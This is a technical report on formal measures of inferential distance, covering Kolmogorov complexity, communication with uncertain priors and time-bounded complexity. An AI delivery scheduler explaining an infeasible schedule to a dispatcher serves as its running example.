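# Description length, proof length and interactive proofs as measures of inferential distance

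## Inferential distance and what a formal measure of it must capture

Inferential distance is the gap between what a listener already knows and what that listener must grasp to see why a claim is true. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, whose essay "Expecting Short Inferential Distances" dates from 22 October 2007 and is now on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning. *Inferential Distance*, the forum's reference entry, defines the distance as the number of steps or concepts that one person has to share with another before the other can understand the point.

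The usual example is explaining evolution. A physicist who has never heard of the theory already knows what evidence is, prefers simple explanations, and expects nature to be orderly and events to have natural causes, so the explainer can go straight to the evidence. A listener with no scientific background first needs to learn what counts as evidence and why some kinds weigh more than others, and a short conversation is unlikely to cover all that.

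Yudkowsky's main claim was that people greatly underestimate these distances. He attributed this to early humans having lived in bands of at most 200 with no writing, where nearly everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to explain where it was, but not what water was for. Modern explainers still assume this shared knowledge, so they go back one step when the listener needs them to go back two or more. The listener then hears an unsupported assertion and concludes that the speaker is a crank, while the speaker concludes that the listener is slow. Yudkowsky offered no data for the evolutionary history. People may instead misjudge how long teaching takes in the same way that they misjudge how long other jobs take, but the concept of inferential distance does not depend on which explanation is right.

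Inferential distance depends on what one counts, and LessWrong's definition has changed. The old wiki entry, LessWrong's *Inferential distance*, described a gap between the explainer and the listener in background knowledge and epistemology (a person's standards for what to believe). The revision history of LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* shows that editors replaced this with the number of steps of inference that person A needs to reach person B's conclusion, and later with the present wording about steps or concepts to share. These are different quantities. Two chess players looking at the same board have the same facts, yet one may see a forced win nine moves deep that the other does not. A single missing fact, such as that a bridge is closed, can also separate two people who reason identically.

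### An early attempt to count the distance in bits

The posts that LessWrong lists under "inferential distance" include "Starting point for calculating inferential distance?", posted by the user JenniferRM on 3 December 2010. JenniferRM liked the idea but worried that it had no clear mathematical definition, and proposed looking for one in information theory.

The unit there is the bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Unlikely messages take more bits. In the best possible code, an event of probability $p$ gets a code word of about $-\log_2 p$ bits, according to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Language as communication 2*. As an example, the notes encode the part of speech of each word in "The ugly man ran quickly to the rhinoceros". The two nouns get two bits each, the verb and the adjective three each, and the four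 words in the common "other" category one each, for a total of 14 bits. A code that used two bits for every word would need 16.

JenniferRM started from a linguist's puzzle about why English translations seemed to need 20 to 40% more bits than the Chinese versions of the same texts, even after a compression program had removed the obvious redundancy. One of the linguist's correspondents suggested that different language communities may accept different risks of being misunderstood. In this account, a speaker has a thought $T$ and chooses an utterance $U$. The hearer starts with a probability $P(T)$ for each possible thought, estimates the probability $P(U \mid T)$ that the speaker would use those words for that thought, and settles on the $T$ that makes $P(U \mid T)\,P(T)$ largest. A short utterance such as "I got it" is therefore enough for a spouse who already knows what "it" is.

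JenniferRM left the application to inferential distance as an exercise, then sketched an experiment. One volunteer would learn a toy problem and explain it to another, a comprehension test would show whether the explanation worked, and researchers would tune compression software until its bit counts matched the test results. Existing texts might also work, such as writings by priests of different religions or academics in different departments.

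A commenter tried to finish the exercise by defining speaker and listener as far apart when the speaker's value of $P(U \mid T)$ is much higher than the listener's, so words that plainly express the thought to the speaker don't do so for the listener. The commenter then noted that this misses cases where a listener decodes a claim perfectly but still thinks it almost certainly false, while the speaker sees it as the inevitable end of a chain of obvious steps. Another reader agreed, saying that in their experience the trouble was usually a lack of background knowledge or habits of thought that made $P(T)$ low, and rarely a misread sentence.

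The objection is sound. A listener who gives common descent one chance in a thousand may understand the words "all species share ancestors" without difficulty. To reach even odds, that listener still needs evidence about a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, or roughly ten bits beyond any information needed to decode the sentence.

Text compression has a second weakness as a measure, because the bit count depends on what the decoder already knows. An old general-purpose compression program used more than 4 bits for each character of English, while a statistical model of three-word sequences, built in 1992, needed 1.75. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated 0.6 to 1.3 bits. His guessers drew on a lifetime of English, which the estimate didn't count. This dependence on prior knowledge is a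 nuisance when comparing languages, but it is close to what a measure of inferential distance needs.

### A scheduler that drops a delivery

Suppose an AI scheduler plans a depot's deliveries. It drops a delivery and tells the dispatcher that no schedule meets all the constraints. In the simplest version, there are eleven deliveries and ten slots, and each slot holds one delivery. The scheduler is the explainer and the dispatcher is the listener. The dispatcher's premise base is the set of statements the dispatcher already accepts and can use without further argument.

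A set of constraints is satisfiable if at least one arrangement meets all of them, and unsatisfiable if none does. The two cases need different kinds of explanation. If a schedule meets the constraints, the scheduler can print it and the dispatcher can check it line by line. If none does, the scheduler has to give a reason that rules out every possible schedule at once.

A dispatcher who can count can give the reason in one sentence: there are eleven deliveries and only ten slots. Written out for a machine without using counting, the problem has 110 yes-or-no variables, one for each pairing of a delivery with a slot. It has 11 constraints of the form "this delivery goes into slot 1 or slot 2 or ... slot 10", and 550 of the form "these two deliveries do not share this slot". A listener who could only try out assignments would have to check $10^{11}$ (a hundred billion) ways of giving each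 delivery a slot, all of which fail.

Researchers on automated planning often meet this situation. Sarwar (2026), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, studies planners for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous quantities such as a water level. No method can decide every planning problem of this kind, so when a planner finds no plan, the task may be impossible or the planner may have been unable to decide it. A dispatcher who is told "no schedule exists" has the same doubt. To explain why a task is impossible, Sarwar uses irreducible infeasible sets, which are sets of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together but can be once any one is removed. In a depot with hundreds of constraints, such a set can identify the few that conflict. In the eleven-delivery case, it does not shorten the explanation, because removing any one of the 561 constraints makes a schedule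 possible, so the set contains all of them. The idea of counting does shorten the explanation, but it is not one of the constraints.

This report often refers to how the work of searching grows with the size of the problem. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$. It runs in exponential time if its running time grows by a constant factor each time $n$ increases by one, as $2^n$ does. At $n = 100$, $n^2$ is 10,000 and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. Trying all $2^n$ combinations of $n$ yes-or-no variables takes exponential time.

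Theorists long conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better in the worst case. This conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, is false, as Cook explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). New algorithms from October 2026 run in time $2^{o(n)}$, so the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. That is still not polynomial time, and nobody knows whether a polynomial method exists. The new algorithms also don't help a depot. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters of OpenAI's version that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

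### Five tests for a measure

A measure of inferential distance must be relative to the listener, as the example of the physicist and the layperson shows, and research on explanation has formalized this. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), the listener revises prior beliefs by weighting each possible state of the world by the probability that the speaker would have given the explanation in that state, much as in the linguists' formula. The goodness of an explanation is the listener's expected payoff from acting on the revised beliefs minus the expected payoff from acting on the old ones. It can be negative, in which case silence would have been better. The same sentence can therefore be a good explanation for one dispatcher and a useless one for another who has different beliefs or a different decision to make.

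A version from planning research comes closer to a distance. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the listener's picture of the task. Their example is a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple. A person who does not know this finds the robot's plan wasteful. One correction, "moving requires a tucked arm", makes the plan the best available in the person's own picture too. The shortest such set of corrections is a natural candidate for the distance. For a dispatcher who believes that the depot has eleven slots today, it might be the single fact that one loading bay is shut. Measuring this distance requires knowing what the listener believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the planner already has the person's model, in the same format as its own,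 and acknowledge that in practice the planner would have to learn it.

Inferential distance may differ in the two directions, so a measure should not assign a single gap to each pair of people. The word "distance" is misleading here because physical distance is normally the same both ways. The dispatcher may need only one fact to follow the scheduler's reasoning, but the scheduler may need years of local history to see why the dispatcher would rather upset one customer than another.

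Explanations also come in steps, so a measure needs a rule for combining their distances. At the least, if an explainer can bring a listener from $A$ to $B$ and then from $B$ to $C$, the distance from $A$ to $C$ should be no more than the sum of the two. Measuring distance in bits suggests a stricter rule, that the total equals the sum. If a listener follows each step with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of following ten in a row is only about 0.35. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each step contributes about 0.15 bits and the ten together about 1.5. For real listeners, the total is probably sometimes less than the sum and sometimes more. A concept learned at one step makes later steps easier, and two unfamiliar concepts may be harder to learn at once than a week apart.

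A measure of inferential distance must count thinking effort as well as words. The correction-counting approach omits this effort because Chakraborti and colleagues assume a listener with as much computing power as the planner, who can work out the best plan from any description of the task. If the dispatcher has a complete and correct list of constraints for a large and complicated day, there is nothing to correct, so the distance is zero. Yet the dispatcher may study the list all morning without seeing why no schedule exists. The chess players have the same problem, and a measure based only on missing information would greatly understate the distance in both cases.

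The hardest requirement is to separate conviction from understanding. Conviction means having sufficient grounds to accept a claim, while understanding means being able to reconstruct the reasons or use them. One of the algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis shows that people can have conviction with little understanding. An internal research model found the result in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and the proof exists in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Hexagon, the repository that hosts the paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Anyone who trusts the checker has excellent grounds to believe the theorem, even if they could not reconstruct the argument. In the depot, a trustworthy "checked: impossible" would convince the dispatcher that the delivery has to be dropped. But only a dispatcher who sees that eleven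 things have to fit into ten places also knows that adding a slot would solve the problem and reordering the vans would not.

### Three candidate measures

Three formal quantities have some claim to measure the distance, and each fits one of LessWrong's wordings better than the others.

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x \mid y)$, corresponds most closely to the gap in background knowledge. If $y$ is what the listener knows and $x$ is what the listener has to learn, then $K(x \mid y)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$, run on a universal machine (a computer that can run any program).

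If inferential distance is counted in steps of inference, one possible measure is proof length, the number of symbols or steps in the shortest proof of a claim within a formal system. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules exact enough for a machine to check whether each step of a proof follows them.

The candidate measure of what one party must share with another is how many messages and how much computing time an interactive proof requires. In such a proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power.

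## Theorems on conditional description length

### Definitions and the choice of machine

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced it independently in the 1960s. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first 10,000 digits of π look random but also have low complexity, because a short program computes them. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) shows by counting that such strings are rare. There are fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, so fewer than one in $2^k$ of the strings of length $n$ have complexity below $n-k$.

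For the conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$, the program also receives $y$ as input. Let $y$ be the dispatcher's premise base and $x$ the full list of today's constraints. A dispatcher who knows everything except which of 16 loading bays is shut lacks $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, plus a small fixed number of bits for the instruction to strike that bay from the list. Only 1,023 programs are shorter than ten bits, so by the same counting argument as before, at most 1,023 strings are less than ten bits away from what any one listener knows.

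The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the invariance theorem limits how much. Let $F$ be any machine that takes a program $p$ and side information $y$. A universal machine $U$ can imitate $F$ if the program begins with a description $s_F$ of how $F$ works, so that $U(s_F\,p, y) = F(p, y)$. The shortest program for $F$ therefore becomes a program for $U$ that is longer by the length of $s_F$:

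$$K_U(x \mid y) \le K_F(x \mid y) + |s_F|.$$

If $F$ is also universal, the same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant that depends on the machines but not on $x$ or $y$. In practice, $s_F$ is a compiler or interpreter, such as a LISP program that runs Java programs.

The constant is negligible for very long strings, but explanations are short. At Shannon's estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, a hundred-word explanation of about 600 characters holds 360 to 780 bits, while a one-kilobyte interpreter takes 8,000 bits. The complexities measured on two equally legitimate machines can therefore differ by more than the length of the whole explanation. One can even build a universal machine that prints one chosen explanation when its program is the single bit 0, and runs $U$ on the rest of the program when the first bit is 1. On that machine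 the chosen explanation has a complexity of 1. Grünwald and Vitányi accordingly warn that a statement of the form "$K(a) = b$" means little, and that the theory is about how complexity grows as strings get longer.

The constant can also include part of the inferential distance. A layperson who doesn't know what counts as evidence differs from a physicist partly in how they process what they hear, which corresponds to a difference between machines. One can move those habits into $y$, but only by writing an explicit description of them.

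### Explaining in stages

The rule for splitting a description into parts is the chain rule, which Bennett, Gacs and colleagues (1998), in *Information Distance*, state as

$$K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x, K(x)) + O(1).$$

Here $K(x,y)$ is the complexity of the pair and $O(1)$ is an error bounded by a constant. Dropping the extra $K(x)$ from the condition introduces at most a logarithmic error and gives the simpler form $K(x,y) \approx K(x) + K(y \mid x)$.

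The complexity of the pair $(x,y)$ is at most the complexity of $x$ plus that of $y$ given $x$, up to logarithmic terms, because a program for $x$ followed by a program that gets $y$ from $x$ produces both. The reverse inequality needs a counting argument. Suppose the pair has complexity $m$. Fewer than $2^{m+1}$ pairs have complexity $m$ or less. Suppose about $2^e$ of them begin with $x$. Given $x$, about $e$ bits then specify $y$ by its place in a list of these pairs. At most about $2^{m-e}$ strings can begin that many pairs, so about $m-e$ bits specify $x$. Together the two descriptions take about $m$ bits, up to logarithmic terms.

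Symmetry of information means that, up to a logarithmic term, $x$ contains as much information about $y$ as $y$ does about $x$. The number of bits that knowing one string saves in describing the other is their mutual information, $I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y)$, which stays the same when $x$ and $y$ are swapped.

A larger depot has 16 bays and 8 vans. Each bay serves two vans, and each van uses four bays. One van has broken down and is blocking one of its bays, and the scheduler has to explain which van and which bay. Naming the bay first takes 4 bits, and naming the van then takes only 1 more. Naming the van first takes 3 bits, and naming the bay then takes 2. Both orders take 5 bits in total, and in both the first fact saves 2 bits on the second.

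So the order of the stages makes no difference to the total, and neither does their number, apart from a small cost for marking where each one ends. A detour can only add to the total. For any intermediate string $y$, as Bauwens (2020), in *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance*, notes,

$$K(x \mid z) \le K(x \mid y) + K(y \mid z) + O(\log(K(x \mid y) + K(y \mid z))).$$

A listener who starts from $z$ and learns $y$ before $x$ may learn material that $x$ does not need. Teaching a general concept first can still shorten the total description when several claims depend on it. A concept that takes 50 bits to describe and shortens each of five later claims by 20 bits reduces the total by 50 bits. But many teachers break up a single claim because students cannot take it in all at once, and $K$ does not measure that benefit.

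### Why a symmetric distance suits explanation badly

Bennett and colleagues wanted an absolute distance between two individual strings. They defined it as the length of the shortest program that computes $x$ from $y$ and also $y$ from $x$. Such a program cannot be shorter than either $K(x \mid y)$ or $K(y \mid x)$, and one might expect it to need their sum. They proved that it needs only the larger of the two, up to a logarithmic term:

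$$E(x,y) = \max\{K(x \mid y),\, K(y \mid x)\}.$$

A single program can convert $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$ because the information missing in each direction can overlap. If $x$ and $y$ are unrelated random strings of $n$ bits, the string that has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree turns either one into the other. The program therefore needs only about $n$ bits, while two separate programs would need about $2n$ in total.

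Bauwens gives a short proof of the general case. The proof starts with a line between every two strings that are each less than $n$ bits from the other. Fewer than $2^n$ lines meet at any string, so $2^{n+1}$ colours are enough to give lines that meet different colours. The program is the name of the line's colour, which takes $n+1$ bits. Anyone who has the string at one end can follow the line of that colour to the other end. The proof gives the formula to within a constant for programs that need not mark their own end. For self-delimiting programs, which must mark their own end, Bauwens showed that the error can reach the order of $\log\log n$, correcting an earlier published claim.

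Apart from such small errors, $E$ behaves like a physical distance, and this makes it a poor measure of explanation, because an explainer needs only the one-way quantity $K(x \mid y)$. Suppose the scheduler could tell the dispatcher everything relevant in 4 bits, while the dispatcher's years of local history would take a million bits to pass on. The distance between them is a million bits, even after the dispatcher has understood the scheduler perfectly. $E$ also puts experts far from what they know. If $y$ contains $x$ and 10,000 bits of other knowledge, then $K(x \mid y)$ is close to zero but $E(x,y)$ is about 10,000.

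### Writing for a listener whose knowledge is unknown

By definition, some program of $K(x \mid y)$ bits takes the listener from $y$ to $x$. Finding it would seem to require knowing $y$, and explainers rarely know exactly what their listeners know. Andrej Muchnik proved that this knowledge is almost unnecessary. In the form given by Musatov, Romashchenko and Shen (2009), in *Variations on Muchnik's Conditional Complexity Theorem*, for every two strings $x$ and $y$ there is a message $p$ of at most $K(x \mid y)$ bits such that

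$$K(x \mid p, y) = O(\log K(x)) \quad\text{and}\quad K(p \mid x) = O(\log K(x)).$$

The first condition means that the listener can recover $x$ from the message with a few extra bits. The second means that someone who has $x$ but not $y$ can produce the message, also with a few extra bits. Without the second condition, the theorem would only restate the definition of $K(x \mid y)$.

The proof uses fingerprints. Suppose $x$ has $n$ bits and $K(x \mid y)$ is less than $k$. The explainer and listener agree on a table that gives every string of up to $n$ bits a modest number of possible fingerprints, each about $k$ bits long. The listener works through all the strings with a description shorter than $k$ bits given $y$. There are fewer than $2^k$ of these, and $x$ is one of them. As each string turns up, the listener assigns it one of its fingerprints that is still free. Musatov and colleagues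 show that, with a suitable table, there is always a free one. The message is the fingerprint assigned to $x$. The explainer can list the possible fingerprints of $x$ without knowing $y$, and the few extra bits identify the one that the listener's procedure would choose.

The Slepian–Wolf theorem, a related result in Shannon's theory, concerns long sequences of random draws instead of single strings. According to *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011), neither theorem seems to follow from the other.

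Randomness can replace the extra bits. Bauwens and Zimand (2019), in *Universal almost optimal compression and Slepian-Wolf coding in probabilistic polynomial time*, built a randomized polynomial-time sender that takes only $x$, a target length $m$ and a tolerated error probability $\varepsilon$. The listener recovers $x$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ as long as $m$ exceeds $K(x \mid y)$ by a margin of order $\log m \cdot \log(|x|/\varepsilon)$. In their example, the sender has the new version of a file and the listener has an old one. The sender can transmit little more than the difference without having seen the old version. They also proved that some randomness is essential, because a deterministic, computable sender with this guarantee would need a margin of at least $n-6$ bits for an $n$-bit string and so would save almost nothing.

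The explainer still has to know roughly how large the gap is. Suppose the dispatcher can narrow today's list of constraints to 1,024 candidates, and the scheduler sends a random 20-bit fingerprint of the true list. The chance that any of the 1,023 wrong lists has the same fingerprint is at most 0.1%. If the dispatcher actually has a million candidates, that chance is about 61%, so the fingerprint fails to identify the true list more often than not.

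One message can serve listeners who know different things. Musatov and colleagues give a version of the theorem for two listeners with unrelated knowledge, in which the message for one is the beginning of the message for the other. *Topological arguments for Kolmogorov complexity* (2012) states it for $m$ listeners. The scheduler could thus send one message to the dispatcher, the driver and the customer, and each could stop reading after about as many bits as they lack.

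A 20-bit fingerprint is not an explanation, though, because the listener has to generate candidates until one fits, which may take longer than any time limit that could be computed in advance. Human explainers usually start from what the listener already believes. This saves almost no bits, so the advantage must be that it saves the listener effort.

### Misjudging what the listener expects

Muchnik's theorem treats the listener's knowledge as a string. One can also treat it as a probability distribution over the messages the speaker might have in mind. In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011) studied a speaker with distribution $P$ and a listener with a different distribution $Q$. The two distributions are $\alpha$-close if neither assigns any message more than $\alpha$ times the probability that the other does. The speaker knows $\alpha$ but not $Q$.

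When both sides share $P$, the average message needs about $H(P)$ bits, where $H(P) = \sum_m P(m)\log_2(1/P(m))$ is the entropy, the average amount of information in a message. The usual codes that achieve this break down if the two distributions differ even slightly. The scheme of Juba and colleagues uses a shared, ambiguous dictionary instead, in which each message has one random code word of every length and different messages may share a code word. The listener takes a code word to mean whichever of its messages is most probable under $Q$. The speaker uses the shortest code word for which the intended message is more than $\alpha^2$ times as probable, under $P$, as any other message that shares it. One factor of $\alpha$ allows for a listener who underrates the intended message, and the other for a listener who overrates a rival. Fewer than $\alpha^2/P(m)$ rivals are probable enough to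 matter, and separating $m$ from them takes about the logarithm of that number in bits. The average length is therefore at most

$$H(P) + 2\log_2\alpha + 2.$$

Juba and colleagues saw this as a reason why natural language is ambiguous, since an unambiguous code has to give every possible message its own code word, however obvious the message is in context. They also noted that every scheme must use about $\log_2\alpha$ extra bits for some distributions, and asked whether any scheme needed only that many or whether $2\log_2\alpha$ were necessary.

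Braverman and Juba (2018) proved in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* that for every error-free scheme and every sufficiently large $\alpha$, there are $\alpha$-close distributions for which the scheme needs at least $2\log_2\alpha - 3\log_2\log_2\alpha - O(1)$ bits more than the best code for a shared distribution. If the speaker accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of being misunderstood, an average of $H(P) + \log_2\alpha + \log_2(1/\varepsilon) + 1$ bits is enough. They showed that in this case, when $\alpha > 1/\varepsilon$, the number of extra bits is at least $\log_2\alpha + \log_2(1/\varepsilon) - \frac{9}{2}\log_2\log_2\alpha - O(1)$.

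The factor of two arises because the speaker does not know what the listener has ruled out. Suppose there are $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible reasons for dropping a delivery, and the dispatcher has narrowed them down to 1,024. The dispatcher needs only 10 more bits to identify the right one. But the scheduler does not know which reasons are on the shortlist, and any two reasons might both be on it. To rule out mistakes, the scheduler must give every reason a different code word, which takes 20 bits if the words are of equal length. A random 16-bit fingerprint of the reason is enough if a 1.6% risk of a mistake is acceptable.

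The general bounds give similar figures. Let $H(P)$ be 2 bits and $\alpha$ be 1,024, so the dispatcher may consider the true reason about a thousand times less likely than the scheduler does. With shared expectations, a standard code takes at most 3 bits on average. With the mismatch, the error-free scheme takes at most $2 + 20 + 2 = 24$ bits, and the scheme that fails one time in 64 takes at most $2 + 10 + 6 + 1 = 19$. The lower bound is less informative at this size because it is about 10 extra bits minus an unspecified constant.

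A thousandfold mismatch adds around 20 bits, which by Shannon's estimate is 15 to 33 characters of English, or a few words. This is far too little to account for explanations that take hours. The model assumes that the listener has every possible message in mind and gives each a probability above zero. A listener who lacks the concept gives it zero probability, so no finite $\alpha$ is large enough. In the model, a message also counts as delivered once the listener knows what the speaker meant, whether or not the listener believes it.

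The shared dictionary is another strong assumption. Its code words have to be random and independent of both parties' beliefs, whereas real vocabularies depend on what people believe. Haramaty and Sudan therefore looked for schemes with no shared randomness in *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (2012). In their example, Alice and Bob rank the same $N$ films, and no film's position differs by more than two places between the lists. Alice's favourite must be among Bob's top three, so his uncertainty about it is at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. But Alice does not know which three films those are, and Haramaty and Sudan could not determine whether she can name her favourite in a number of bits that does not grow with $N$.

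For the general problem, they give two deterministic schemes, with $\Delta = \log_2\alpha$. The first makes no errors and has an average length of $O(H(P) + \Delta + \log\log N)$, where $N$ is the number of possible messages. This grows slowly with $N$, since $\log_2\log_2 N$ is only 6 for $N = 2^{64}$. The second fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$ and has an average length of at most $\exp(H(P)/\varepsilon + \Delta\log^* N)$, where $\exp(x)$ means $c^x$ for some fixed $c$, and $\log^* N$ is the number of times the logarithm must be applied to $N$ to reach 1. Even for $N = 2^{65536}$, $\log^* N$ is only 5, but the bound is now exponential in the entropy. *Coloring Chains for Compression with Uncertain Priors* (Golowich, 2017) improved the upper and lower bounds on the graph-colouring problem behind the second scheme, but did not settle whether the dependence on $N$ can be removed.

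Dictionaries that almost match are nearly as good as identical ones. Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues (2014), in *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness*, adapted the random dictionary to two parties whose copies disagree on some of the bits, by using longer code words and correcting the errors. If $\rho$ is the correlation between matching bits, the average length is at most

$$\frac{1+\epsilon}{1-h((1-\rho)/2)}\,\bigl(H(P) + 2\Delta + c\bigr).$$

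Here $h(q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes, and $c$ depends on $\epsilon$, $\rho$ and the tolerated chance of failure. If the copies disagree on 5% of their bits, the fraction is about 1.4, so messages become about 40% longer, not counting the constant.

All these counts of extra bits apply to a single message from a speaker who gets no reply. Braverman and Juba point out that if the listener can tell the speaker when to stop, the number of extra bits is essentially the relative entropy, an average of $\log_2(P(m)/Q(m))$ that never exceeds $\log_2\alpha$. Over a long series of messages, the number of extra bits per message goes to zero. In *Round-Preserving Asymptotic Compression of Prior-Free Interactive Protocols*, Padda and Touchette (2025) let the two parties estimate from their own data how their strings are related.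 The parties can then reach the Slepian–Wolf rate, which is the entropy of the speaker's data given the listener's, without a known distribution or shared randomness. A dispatcher and a scheduler who work together every day should therefore need extra bits for their mismatch mainly at the start.

An explainer may also misjudge which question the listener wants answered. Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues (2015), in *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty*, gave Alice an input $x$ and Bob an input $y$. Bob wants the value of a function $g(x,y)$, but Alice knows only a function $f$ that usually agrees with it. Agreeing on a common function first can take more bits than sending all of $x$. If the inputs are statistically independent, Alice can skip this step and send only a constant factor more bits than she would need without the uncertainty, with a somewhat higher chance of error. If the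 inputs are strongly related, there are cases where one bit would be enough if Alice knew $g$, but because she doesn't, they need on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits for inputs of length $n$, however many messages they exchange.

### A quantity that can only be bounded from above

As a measure of inferential distance, $K(x \mid y)$ has the advantage of depending on the listener, through $y$. It is also directional. However, it ignores computing time. For a listener who has a complete list of constraints, the verdict "no schedule exists" is only a few bits away, because a short instruction to try every schedule is enough to derive it.

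No program can compute $K$ for every string. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is greater than $n$. That program needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to specify $n$, plus a constant for the search. For large $n$ it is much shorter than $n$ bits, yet it prints a string that no program of $n$ bits or fewer can print. This contradiction resembles the paradox of "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words", a phrase that describes the number in thirteen. The same argument applies to $K(x \mid y)$ for any fixed $y$.

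One can find upper bounds on description length by running all programs in parallel, giving each a little more time in turn, and recording the shortest that has printed $x$ so far. The estimate falls towards the true value and eventually reaches it, but in general there is no way to tell when it has. Grünwald and Vitányi call this procedure excessively slow and recommend using the output length of an ordinary compression program such as gzip. A language model can serve the same purpose. A successful explanation also gives an upper bound. If a listener who has $y$ can reconstruct $x$ from a message of 500 bits, then $K(x \mid y)$ is at most 500 plus a constant that depends on how the listener decodes messages. A shorter message that also works would show that the first was longer than necessary, but no general method can certify that a message is the shortest possible.

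## Theorems on listeners with limited computing time

### Listeners who know every consequence

One short program can find a proof of any provable claim. It goes through all strings of symbols in order of length, checks whether each is a valid proof of the claim, and stops at the first that is. The same program works for every claim, so its length is a constant. If $y$ contains the axioms and the claim, and $x$ is the first proof the program finds, then

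$$K(x \mid y) = O(1).$$

So the dispatcher needs only a program of a fixed number of bits to get both the scheduler's verdict and a proof of it, however complicated the day is. Given the usual axioms of mathematics, the same program would eventually print a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Conditional complexity therefore treats listeners as if they knew every consequence of what they know, which philosophers call logical omniscience. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a paradox. Mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms, yet applying a procedure $f$ to a string $x$ can add little more information than the length of the procedure: $K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, learned megabytes of weights. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by this inequality the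 weights contain almost no new information.

### Deadlines and hints

The most direct way to model a listener with limited computing time is to limit how long the program may run. The time-bounded complexity $K^t(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ from $y$ within $t$ steps, where $t$ may depend on the length of $x$. As $t$ grows, $K^t(x \mid y)$ falls towards $K(x \mid y)$. Unlike $K$, $K^t$ is computable, because one can run every program up to a given length for $t$ steps and see which ones print $x$. The choice of machine affects running time as well as program length. A universal machine may need more steps than the machine it simulates, by a factor of order $\log t$ according to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022).

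Limiting the program's running time does not help if $x$ is only the verdict, because a short, fast program can print "no schedule exists" whether or not the statement is true. To measure inferential distance, $x$ must include the grounds for the verdict, such as a proof that the dispatcher can check.

The difference $K^t(x \mid y) - K(x \mid y)$ is the number of extra bits a listener needs because computing time is limited. Without the side information $y$, it is called computational depth, and Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, note that it can be as large as the length $n$ of the string. This is because there are fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits, so there is at least one $n$-bit string that none of them prints within $t$ steps. The first such string has $K^t(x) \ge n$. But a slower program can find it by running all the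 short programs for $t$ steps, and that program needs only $n$ and $t$ as input, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits if $t$ is a simple function such as $n^2$. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008) study strings of this kind in *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) applies a similar idea to cryptography, using functions that a computer can evaluate in time $T$, but whose output has high complexity given the input for anyone with much less time than $T$.

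Leonid Levin's measure $Kt$ combines length and time in one number:

$$Kt(x \mid y) = \min\{|p| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil : p \text{ outputs } x \text{ from } y \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\}.$$

Suppose that on some other day a schedule does exist, that it consists of 60 yes-or-no decisions, and that only one combination works. The scheduler can send all 60 answers, and the dispatcher can check them immediately. Without a hint, the dispatcher's computer has to try up to $2^{60}$ combinations, which takes about 36 years at a billion a second. Each bit of the hint halves the search, so a 30-bit hint leaves about one second of work. If each trial counts as one step, a hint of $k$ bits leaves up to $2^{60-k}$ steps, so $Kt$ is about $k + (60-k) = 60$ plus a constant, whatever the length of the hint.

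This exchange rate makes $Kt$ roughly the logarithm of the time a listener needs to find $x$ without an explainer. The listener could run all programs side by side and give each program of length $\ell$ a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the time. A program that needs $t$ steps then finishes after about $2^{\ell}t$ steps, so the search takes about $2^{Kt}$ steps, provided the listener recognizes $x$ on seeing it.

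However, $Kt$ is a poor guide to how much an explainer should say. In the example, it gives equal weight to the first 30 bits of the hint, which save 36 years, and the last 30, which save a second. An explainer who knows roughly how long the listener will spend should use $K^t$ with that time as $t$. A day for which no schedule exists is harder in another way, because there may be no short proof for a hint to point to.

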